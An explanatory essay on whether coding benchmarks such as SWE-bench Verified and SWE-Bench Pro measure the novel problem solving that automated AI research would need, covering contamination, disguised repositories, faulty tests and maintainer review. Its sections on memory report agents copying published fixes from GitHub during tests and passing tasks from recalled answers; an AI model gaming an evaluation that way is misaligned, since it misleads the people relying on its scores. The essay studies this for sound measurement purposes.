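# Can coding benchmarks measure the novel problem solving that automated AI research would need?

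## What does a coding benchmark test, and what does AI research require?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of checking the answers. Companies and academics run language models on the tasks and report the share that each model solves. Since 2023, the best-known benchmarks have used bugs that people reported and fixed in real software projects. The model is given the code as it was before the fix and has to fix the bug itself. Forecasters of AI progress watch these scores because writing code takes up much of an AI researcher's day, and AI systems that could do researchers' work might speed up the development of AI. But fixing a known bug is a different job from doing research, and a model could score well on these benchmarks by remembering the answers, adapting familiar methods, or working out something new.

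### How a task is made

The pattern comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software in public. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The team kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and it changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and discarded any pull request that would not install or run, or for which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. A benchmark built from already resolved issues in this way is a *mined benchmark*.

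Each task has the text of the issue, a snapshot of the whole repository (the project's code) from just before the fix, the human fix (the *gold patch*), and the tests. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The others, regression tests, pass both before and after, and catch a fix that breaks something else. The model gets the issue and the snapshot, but not the gold patch or these *hidden tests*. It writes a patch, and a program applies the patch and runs both kinds of test. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch.

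In the original set, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The human fix, called the gold patch, changes 33 lines on average. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, and only 4.8% when it was given the files that the human fix had edited.

### One task, from ticket to grade

The task django\_\_django-11099 is about as small as a coding task gets. Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes two validators that check whether a username is acceptable. Both used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits, underscores and a few punctuation marks. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the validators accepted usernames that ended with one. Grosse reported this to Django's bug tracker in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. He explained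 the cause, named the module that held the validators, gave a corrected pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`, and called the change trivial.

All of that is in the text the model receives. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file. It keeps `^` because a reviewer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, so a model that pasted in Grosse's version would also pass.

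The grading is just as direct. The revised tests require each validator to reject one more username, the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. These tests survive in Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the file. The old code accepts the username and so fails the tests, which the patched code passes. Neighbouring tests on password length and all-digit passwords serve as the regression tests. The task's record, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, lists one more test that must go from failing to passing. It concerns a help message about passwords, which the fix has no obvious way of affecting, and its inclusion is probably an accident of how the pipeline logged its results.

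### SWE-bench Verified

Other tasks had worse faults. In one, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) used this case to argue that the original benchmark underestimated what models could do.

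To repair it, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 randomly drawn tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a rating of 2 or more, a deliberately strict rule that eliminated 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the set to 500 at random. Even so, the developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour and that 196 would take less than fifteen minutes. The fixes are also shorter than in the parent set. In a sample that METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) drew from Verified, the gold patches changed about 17 lines on average.

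OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, counted the ability to complete software tasks without help as part of "Medium" risk in model autonomy. A test full of impossible tasks could hide that ability, so OpenAI had its own reason to fix the test. Other laboratories adopted the new version because its tasks looked like real work, a computer could grade them, and they ran in standardised software containers. It also left plenty of room to improve, since GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 33.2%. Another attraction was the public leaderboard. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by September 2025, 74 of them from companies.

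Companies came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they launched models. By early 2026, the best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI then announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data.

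### What AI researchers do

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. They described a cycle of finding a problem they think they can make progress on, forming a hypothesis, building and running an experiment, and using the result to decide what to try next. The first steps seemed to take little time, but coding and debugging took a lot, including for senior researchers.

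More recent schemes divide the same loop into more steps. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, named after the US government's database of occupations, is a catalogue of research tasks from June 2026. Its six headings are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The table below uses a slightly different division, which keeps the decision to give up as a separate step. Its example is a team that wants a language model to handle long documents more efficiently.

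| Stage of research | In the example | In an issue-fixing task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that long documents matter more than, say, better training data | Absent: the issue is the problem |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing that each word needs to be compared with only a few others | Small: guessing the cause of a bug, unless the reporter has already given it |
| Designing an experiment | Picking the model size, the comparison and the measure of success | Mostly absent: a model may write a script to reproduce the bug, but other people wrote the test that counts |
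| Implementing it | Rewriting the model's code and getting it to run | Present in full |
| Interpreting the result | Working out whether a small gain is real and would hold in a larger model | Small: reading error messages |
| Abandoning a line | Stopping after three weeks of flat results | Small: a model can drop one attempted fix for another, but never the issue |

SWE-bench includes a task only after a human fix has passed the tests, so every task is known to have a solution, usually a short one. Researchers have no guarantee that a question has an answer, and much of their skill is in guessing which questions they can answer. This is part of what the field calls *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

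Research results are also harder to interpret than benchmark results, in a way the table can't show. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The interviewee wouldn't know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake, whereas a failing test in Django leaves no such doubt. Another interviewee pointed out that code can run without errors and still give mathematically wrong results.

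An issue-fixing task therefore contains one full stage of research and parts of three or four others. That is a respectable share of the working hours, since the full stage takes the most time. But hours are a poor guide to what slows research down. Once machines do the coding, the remaining steps set the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, likewise says that the tasks hardest to automate limit progress. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

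### Recall, interpolation and new derivation

The stages describe what kind of work a task involves. Separately, tasks vary in how original the work has to be, which can be treated as a spectrum with three regions.

*Recall* means solving a task by reproducing all or part of a solution seen in training. OpenAI tested for this with the username task, giving Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the label django\_\_django-11099 and asking for the task and its fix. The model produced the new pattern and the correct line numbers. An equivalent in machine learning would be writing out Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, from its published pseudocode.

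*Interpolation* means solving an unseen task by combining or adapting known methods. A model that has never seen the username bug but has learned how `$` and `\Z` differ can find the two patterns, replace `$` with `\Z` and pass the tests. Django's maintainers had earlier made much the same change in other validators to close a security hole. Owen's interviews include an example from machine learning, in which one researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, and sparse attention saves computation by skipping most of the pairs. Sparse attention already existed, and the researcher's work was to fit it to a new setting and see what happened.

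*New derivation* means solving a task with a component that no existing source supplies. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, a method that no library or textbook contained. Programs that multiply large matrices could then run faster. For machine learning, one of Owen's interviewees pointed to training methods that fail on small models and start working only at very large scale, so whoever first finds such a method cannot have copied it from an earlier success.

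The borders between the three are blurry, because historians can find a forerunner for almost any idea and most real solutions mix the three. Where a solution falls also depends on who produces it and when. A programmer who types in Strassen's method today, for example, is recalling it. Benchmarks that grade by running tests can't make these distinctions, because the finished patch doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Two models that submit the same two-line change to Django get the same mark, even if one remembered it and the other worked it out by reasoning about line breaks.

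Real AI research includes work that mostly combines known ideas. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, brought together attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all of which other people had published within the previous three years. Its inventors also made original contributions, most importantly the decision to drop the step-by-step processing that earlier language models relied on. Much successful work in the field is more modest than that. If AI systems could interpolate well, cheaply and around the clock, they might take over much of AI research without deriving anything new in the strict sense.

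Owen showed his eight interviewees two sample tasks, swapping sparse attention into an existing model and finding a bug in GPU code. Six expected an AI that could do such tasks alone to automate a substantial part of their working hours. The other two objected that their real work was more open-ended than either task. One interviewee estimated that an AI that could do the first task would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

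### Why forecasters want a measure

Owen notes that guesses about when AI will be able to do all of an AI researcher's work range from years to centuries. If the early dates are right, each generation of systems could help build the next, and governments and safety researchers would have little time to react. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring how far such automation has come. It also warned that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. Forecasters would like a score that rises when models get better at the stages of research that people still do themselves, but not when models have merely seen more of the answers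 in training.

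## How much of a high score on public issues is memory?

The bugs in SWE-bench, their fixes and the discussions around them have been on the public web for years, and AI companies train their models on public code, so almost every model has probably been trained on some of the answers. It is much harder to tell how much this raises their scores. The tests can't detect recall, so researchers have had to estimate its effect indirectly, for example by asking a model for details it couldn't have got from the question, or by disguising the code so that memory doesn't help.

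### Naming the file without seeing the code

An agent normally starts an issue-fixing task by searching the repository for the faulty code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the issue text, with no access to the repository, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch had edited. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 76% right on SWE-bench Verified. On 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model scored above 53% according to the abstract, though the paper's bar chart shows a score of 56%.

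When a model gets half the files right without seeing any code, a good deal of its success comes from guesses that an experienced Python programmer could make, not from memory. About a quarter of the issues in both groups contained a path or an import statement that gave the file away. When Liang and colleagues left those out, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects. The other projects are so well known that their code is almost certainly in the training data as well, but unlike the Verified issues, theirs were never part of SWE-bench.

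The chart also shows that o3 scored 69% on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset and 59% on newer issues from the same twelve projects. It scored 55% on the seven outside projects, so most of the drop occurs within the familiar repositories. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the models' familiarity with those twelve repositories, but memory of particular issues explains the results at least as well.

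*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that comparing an older set of tasks with a newer one changes the tasks as well as the models' exposure to them, so the difference in scores alone can't isolate the effect of memory. Newer bugs in a mature project may be harder to locate.

Two of Liang and colleagues' other experiments are harder to explain in this way, because they tested for memory of the code itself. In one, they removed the functions that the gold patch had changed from each file and asked the models to write them back. They then measured what share of five-token runs (tokens are words or pieces of words) matched the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 35% on Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on the outside projects. But a repaired function is mostly the old function, which had been public for years, so a match may only show that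 the model had memorized Django's source code.

In the other experiment, the models were given only the lines just before the gold patch's change, without the issue or any hint that something was wrong. Claude 4 Opus still reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini, the lowest scorer, did so in 11.7%. Some of those blocks are short enough to match by chance. But the rate for Anthropic's models rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus within about a year, and a better understanding of bugs would not explain why a model completes a fix for a bug that nobody has described to it.

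### Recovering the fix

OpenAI tested more directly whether models had memorized the patches. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and the tests, and it had up to 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the reply revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompt. A second judge checked the strongest cases for hints that GPT-5 had accidentally given. All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the issue text for some tasks, as Gemini did for the username task.

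The published examples are a little weaker than OpenAI suggests. Given a task number and part of a sentence about a database query at login, GPT-5.2 produced the new condition from the fix: `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, where it would reject people who log in with, say, an email address instead of a username. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they had been in the public code before anyone repaired the bug. OpenAI also did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recover. Its probes do establish that contamination affects models from three competing companies, and that it was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where no model produced a complete gold patch.

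The best evidence that a model can pass a task from memory came from an ordinary attempt at one. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI's example is django\_\_django-14725, a request for a way to stop Django forms that edit several database records at once from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, the name Django's maintainers chose, which doesn't appear in the issue. A programmer who built a working version of the feature but called the parameter `allow_new` would fail the tests.

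In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django 4.1 did add the parameter, and its release notes mention it. So the model could recall the name rather than guess it, and write the rest of the code itself. A search for copied text would not catch this, because every passing patch has to contain the name. This kind of memory helps most when the tests require something the issue leaves out, which is common among the tasks that models usually fail.

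In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. For each of the username and login tasks, the model wrote the same patch in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without reasoning first. All ten patches passed the tests, although the model had not seen the repository. On one Astropy task it also repeated a patch without reasoning, but the patch was unlike the gold patch and failed. Song attributes this to memory of some other solution. On the other six tasks, the model analysed the problem first and its patches varied.

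Song treats repetition as a sign of recall, but an easy task would also produce it. The username report already contains the corrected pattern, so the patches have little room to vary. Stronger evidence of memory is that the patches fitted files the model hadn't opened. To write them, the model had to remember Django's code, though not necessarily the fix.

One of Song's six reasoned tasks was the Astropy task that Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted from in OpenAI's probe. Opus 4.6 wrote five different versions of a fix for it. Song concludes that a task can be contaminated for one model but not for the next. But Opus 4.5 may have known only the old code and never the fix.

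*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a rate across the whole benchmark. Experts split each Verified issue into pieces, ordered from vague to specific, and showed them one at a time to a model that had no access to the code. After each piece, they checked whether the model's reply contained correct details that it had not yet been told. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and produced actual lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer to use because the 65% includes tasks on which the model only named the right file or function, and Liang and colleagues' results on outside projects suggest that models can often guess these.

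### Disguising the repository

Recalling a patch in an interview doesn't prove that the model relies on it during the test. Chen and colleagues therefore built SchrodingerRepo, a tool that gives the agent a disguised copy of the repository when the test begins. The bug, the behaviour of the program and the tests stay the same, but the code no longer looks like anything in the training data. The disguise has four layers:

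- *Rewording the issue.* One language model paraphrases and reorders the bug report, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- *Replacing the names.* The project's own files, classes and functions get new names, used consistently throughout. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay as they are, and software translates the agent's commands back into the original names.
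- *Reordering the files.* Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file, wherever the order makes no difference to the program.
- *Rewriting code near the bug.* A language model rewrites the code that the gold patch would change, so that it does the same thing in a different way and still contains the bug.

For the last two layers, Chen and colleagues ran the test suite to confirm that everything that had worked still worked and that the bug was still there. They limited both layers to the files or passages that the gold patch touches, to save computation. Each model then attempted the tasks in three disguises, and the team averaged the results.

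| Share of SWE-bench Verified solved | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository | 46.8% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 46.8% | 44.6% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 40.4% | 37.2% | 66.8% |
| Files reordered | 43.4% | 43.0% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 44.6% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| All four | 35.6% | 36.2% | 66.8% |

With the full disguise, these models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. It attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its result probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

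Replacing the names accounted for all of DeepSeek's drop in score and most of GPT-5.1's, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. If the models had been matching a familiar bug report to a remembered patch, one might expect rewording to have hurt more. They seem to have relied mainly on knowing where things are in Django or Astropy. Their behaviour supports this interpretation. The two models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail spent more than 80% of their additional steps finding and reading code, and less than a fifth editing and testing. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original repository and 217 with the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times.

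Familiarity with a codebase is a legitimate advantage. Django's maintainers have it too, and they would also be slower if everything in the code were renamed. Using this familiarity is only partly recall, since the model may still have to work out the fix. But it makes the score overestimate how well the model would do on code it hasn't seen. An AI company's private research code is not in the public training data, so a model would have to learn its way around it.

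Chen and colleagues tested whether the score fell just because the disguise makes every task harder. It could, since a class name like `LedgerSuite` gives the reader less information about database queries than `QuerySet` does. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new issues. All 110 were created after the model's release, so it could not have trained on the fixes. If the disguise made tasks harder in themselves, the score should have fallen here too, but it was 17.27% both with and without the disguise. The number of steps rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified.

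Without this control, the experiment might show only that agents do worse with strange names. But the control is weak evidence, because it covers one model and 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. A larger set of new issues and a stronger model would make a better test.

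The choice of models also limits the result. Three of the four are small, cheap members of their families, and GPT-5.1 dates from 2025. None is close to the best systems of late 2026, whose scores might fall by less or by more. DeepSeek-v4-Flash was the strongest of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, and its score fell the least, apparently because it explored the code more thoroughly when it got lost. A frontier agent's score might fall even less. But Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models reproduced more code word for word, so a frontier agent may rely more on memory and its score may fall further.

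### Looking the answer up

An agent with internet access doesn't need to remember a fix if it can find the published one during the test. SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI designed as a harder successor to Verified, has 731 public tasks from 11 actively maintained projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited these tasks and found that a leading model had copied the public fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model still passed only 237 of those 351. The other 114 passes are worth almost 16 percentage points on the benchmark.

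Dan and colleagues also cite another team's parallel repair of the benchmark. When that team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how much results shift for other reasons, and they are far too few to account for the 186.

Memory and lookup can both inflate a score. The people who run a benchmark can prevent lookup by closing the network, as Dan and colleagues did for their revised version, but they can't remove what a model has memorized. On that version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks with no outside access, and some of that may still be recall because the original fixes are public. Recall is also harder to detect, since the record of a run shows which sites the model visited, while recall shows up only in the model's reasoning and patches, if at all.

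Sometimes the model needs neither memory nor the internet, because the task description includes the solution. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches by an early agent built on GPT-4. For 82 of them, about a third, the bug report or its comments already set out the solution. A model that copies a suggested fix from the report has shown that it can read and apply advice, which is useful, but not that it can solve the problem itself.

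### What memory is worth in points

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and it recalls the answers to 18 of them and passes all 18. (This example is hypothetical, although the 18 comes from Chen and colleagues' recall test.) The model has then passed 62 of the 82 tasks it didn't recall, or about 76%. If the recalled tasks are as hard as the others, 76% is a fair estimate of its score without memory, and recall has added about four points. If it would have failed every recalled task without memory, its score would have been 62%. If it would have solved them all anyway, its score would still have been 80%.

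Let *S* be the score, *r* the share of tasks that the model recalled and passed, and *q* the share of those recalled tasks that it would have passed anyway. The score without memory is then *S* − *r*(1 − *q*). This assumes that memory doesn't help with the remaining tasks. The `edit_only` case and the disguised repositories suggest that it helps somewhat, so the score without memory could be below 62%.

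Studies of contamination mostly measure *r*. Sceptics of contamination claims can fairly reply that evidence of exposure can't be used to estimate *q*, since a student who has seen an exam question before may have been able to answer it anyway. Anthropic describes a case like this in the 2026 system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model derived, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the reference solution at the end. Its patch contained the same helper functions as the reference, so the patch alone looks like copying.

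Anthropic also tried to measure how much memorisation affected scores. Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on Verified, against 80.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation, ignoring any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. It then removed every task on which any of the compared models' patches had been flagged. At the filter's main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in Verified and two related benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 also held without the flagged tasks.

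This is good evidence that memory didn't produce most of the improvement from one Claude model to the next. It is weaker evidence about how much memory raised each score, because a filter that looks for copied text misses a remembered parameter name. The Mythos Preview results also suggest that *q* is not always high. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve.

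The SWE-bench Pro audit gives a rough estimate of *q* by analogy. A model looked up the answers to 351 tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) without those answers. If the same share applied to recall, the model in the illustration would have solved about 12 of its 18 recalled tasks anyway, and memory would have added about six points to its score. Memory's true contribution could well be smaller. An agent may look up an answer because it is stuck, which would make the copied tasks harder than average, whereas the fixes that are easiest to remember tend to be short ones for simple bugs. Some of the lost passes would also have failed on a second attempt with or without lookup.

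Six points is at the bottom of the range Chen and colleagues found by a quite different method. Their disguise also removes legitimate familiarity with a project, so it should show a larger effect than recall of fixes alone. For the models tested so far, a reasonable guess is that memory of some kind supplied about 5 to 10 points of a score on Verified, and that the models would have solved most of the same issues without it.

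Verified is probably an extreme case, since few sets of bugs have had so much attention. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of public bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across many computers), shows little sign of memorisation. Of its 204 passing patches, 44 share no line with the public fix. Pass rates hardly varied with the age of the bug (a correlation of −0.11) or the popularity of the project (0.01). *SWE Atlas* (2026), which includes tasks in reorganising code and writing tests, likewise reports that passing solutions looked too different from the originals to be copies. These checks would have revealed wholesale copying, but they can't rule out partial recall.

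A strong coding model is still strong after subtracting 5 to 10 points for memory, but an effect of that size matters when comparing strong models. The best published score on Verified rose only six points, from 74.9%, in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. A newer model with more of the benchmark in its training data could have made much of that gain without being any better at programming.

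## Once memory is set aside, does resolving a known issue take a new idea?

Even without the 5 to 10 points that memory probably adds, the leading models would fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Either the models are inventive, or these bugs don't take much invention to fix. The pass rate alone can't show which, partly because many of the grades it is based on are wrong.

### When the tests are at fault

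As progress on Verified slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had tests or descriptions so faulty that the task was extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

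Most of the faults made the tests too strict. In one task, a user asks for pylint's diagram-drawing tool to use type hints (pylint is a program that checks Python code). The maintainers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, though the issue doesn't mention it. A patch that does everything the user wanted but gives the helper another name fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

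Strict tests lower a model's score by failing correct work, while weak tests raise it. One task in SWE-Bench Pro came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The model had to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. Dan and colleagues found that the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that stored nothing and always reported finding nothing would have passed.

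OpenAI's audit of Verified was poorly suited to catching weak tests, because it looked only at tasks that a model tended to fail, and weak tests let wrong patches pass. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked passing patches in *UTBoost*, using a language model to write extra tests. They found 345 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. Correcting those grades affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

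Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. The model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. If those 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 may have passed some of them by guessing a likely function name or by fixing more than the issue asked for. It may also have remembered some of the missing details, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, so part of the increase from 84% to 97% is probably due to memory.

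When OpenAI dropped Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months by the time OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. It didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticizes both audits for this omission.

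With 30% of the tasks broken, a score of 80.3% is again higher than it should be. Weak tests account for some of the excess, and agents that looked up the published fixes probably account for more. But looking up fixes added about 16 points for the one model Dan and colleagues measured, and the score on Pro rose by 57, so most of the improvement was probably real.

### After the repairs

Dan and colleagues then tried to fix the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults and rewriting instructions. For each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the text alone. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

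Those 480 tasks are two-thirds of the benchmark, but the share of old grades that were wrong could be smaller. For 223 of them, the team changed only the grading files, often so that the grader would run a few relevant tests instead of an entire suite. Real faults usually put the models at a disadvantage. The team classified 403 of the 480 as having a kind of defect that makes correct patches fail, and 56 as having a kind that makes a task too easy.

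An agent could fail a task because the instructions left out one small detail. One task, from a security scanner called vuls, was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the name of its folder and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. None of the agents that the team ran on the original version solved the task. After an engineer added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that the team tried solved it.

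On the repaired benchmark, with the network blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. Even on the 51 tasks that the team identified as hardest, Opus 5 solved 98.0%, while the weakest system solved 52.9%. Pro has therefore reached *saturation* for the best models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish them. Dan and colleagues draw the same conclusion but still recommend the benchmark for comparing cheaper models.

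The team looked for faults partly by studying the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the repairs may have favoured those two models. The effect can't be large, because Kimi K3, a model that played no part in the audit, solved 97.5%.

Issue resolution of this kind is therefore close to solved for public code with clear instructions. Dan and colleagues concede, however, that some of that success may still be recall. If memory helps about as much here as it does on Verified, the best systems would still solve around nine in ten tasks without it.

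### How much the issue gives away

An issue provides three pieces of information that a researcher would love to have: that something is wrong, what correct behaviour looks like, and that a solution exists, since every task comes from an accepted fix.

Some issues contain nearly everything else as well. One task in Verified concerns a function in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The function looks for every number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *p*. The reporter points out that if *a* is itself divisible by *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution too, and that the function misses it. A model that reads this has the bug, the missing case and the mathematics behind it. To fix what the issue describes, it has only to find the function and add the case. (It may still fail. The hidden tests also cover two other issues that the same pull request resolved, which is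 why OpenAI counts this task among the faulty ones.)

In OpenAI's screening, most time estimates were an hour or less and many were under fifteen minutes, which suggests that much of the work in Verified is on this scale. OpenAI explained that the estimates assume an engineer who can work out the solution, so they don't account for getting stuck. A short estimate also doesn't rule out a new idea, since one can come quickly. Still, a developer who expects to choose and write a fix within fifteen minutes probably doesn't expect to need one.

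Pro's tasks are bigger, and many of the fixes span several files, but the models also get more help. Each task includes a list of requirements and a description of the interfaces that the new code must provide. Snorkel AI, which makes a competing benchmark called *Senior SWE-Bench*, presents one of these instructions, presumably a longer one than most, as a cautionary example. The instruction, for adding Google Books as a source of information for the online book catalogue Open Library, is 6,008 characters long and names about 39 elements of the code.

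In 119 of the repaired tasks, the main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction left out. Most of those repairs added a short statement of an exact value, a string, an ordering or the form of a function. Adding these details is the right way to make a test fair, but it leaves the model even less to work out. Any benchmark that grades by fixed tests has this problem, because its engineers can be fair to every reasonable solution only by spelling out whatever the tests will check.

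Experienced programmers may object that this understates how hard debugging can be. Many bug reports describe only a symptom, and the cause can be far away in the code. Snorkel AI builds its bug tasks from cases in which the original developers needed logs, performance measurements or careful reproduction of the fault. Someone working on a bug like that guesses at a cause, works out what the logs would show if the guess were right, and checks. This is inference, and it resembles how a researcher tests a hypothesis.

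But the inference is easier than it would be in research, because the cause is somewhere in code that people wrote and the model can read, and the test for success is already defined. The repair nearly always consists of familiar steps, such as adding a missing check, correcting a condition or putting a call in the right place. In the terms used earlier, most hard debugging is interpolation. Some fixes may well have needed a new algorithm, but a pass rate would not distinguish them from the rest.

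### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes the tests. The evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in Verified, to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would any other contribution. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them years before.

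METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, and the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the older Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. The agents had only one attempt, without the comments that human contributors normally get and act on, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of finished work than it seems. However, the maintainers' complaints were about correctness and tidiness, and they were not judging originality.

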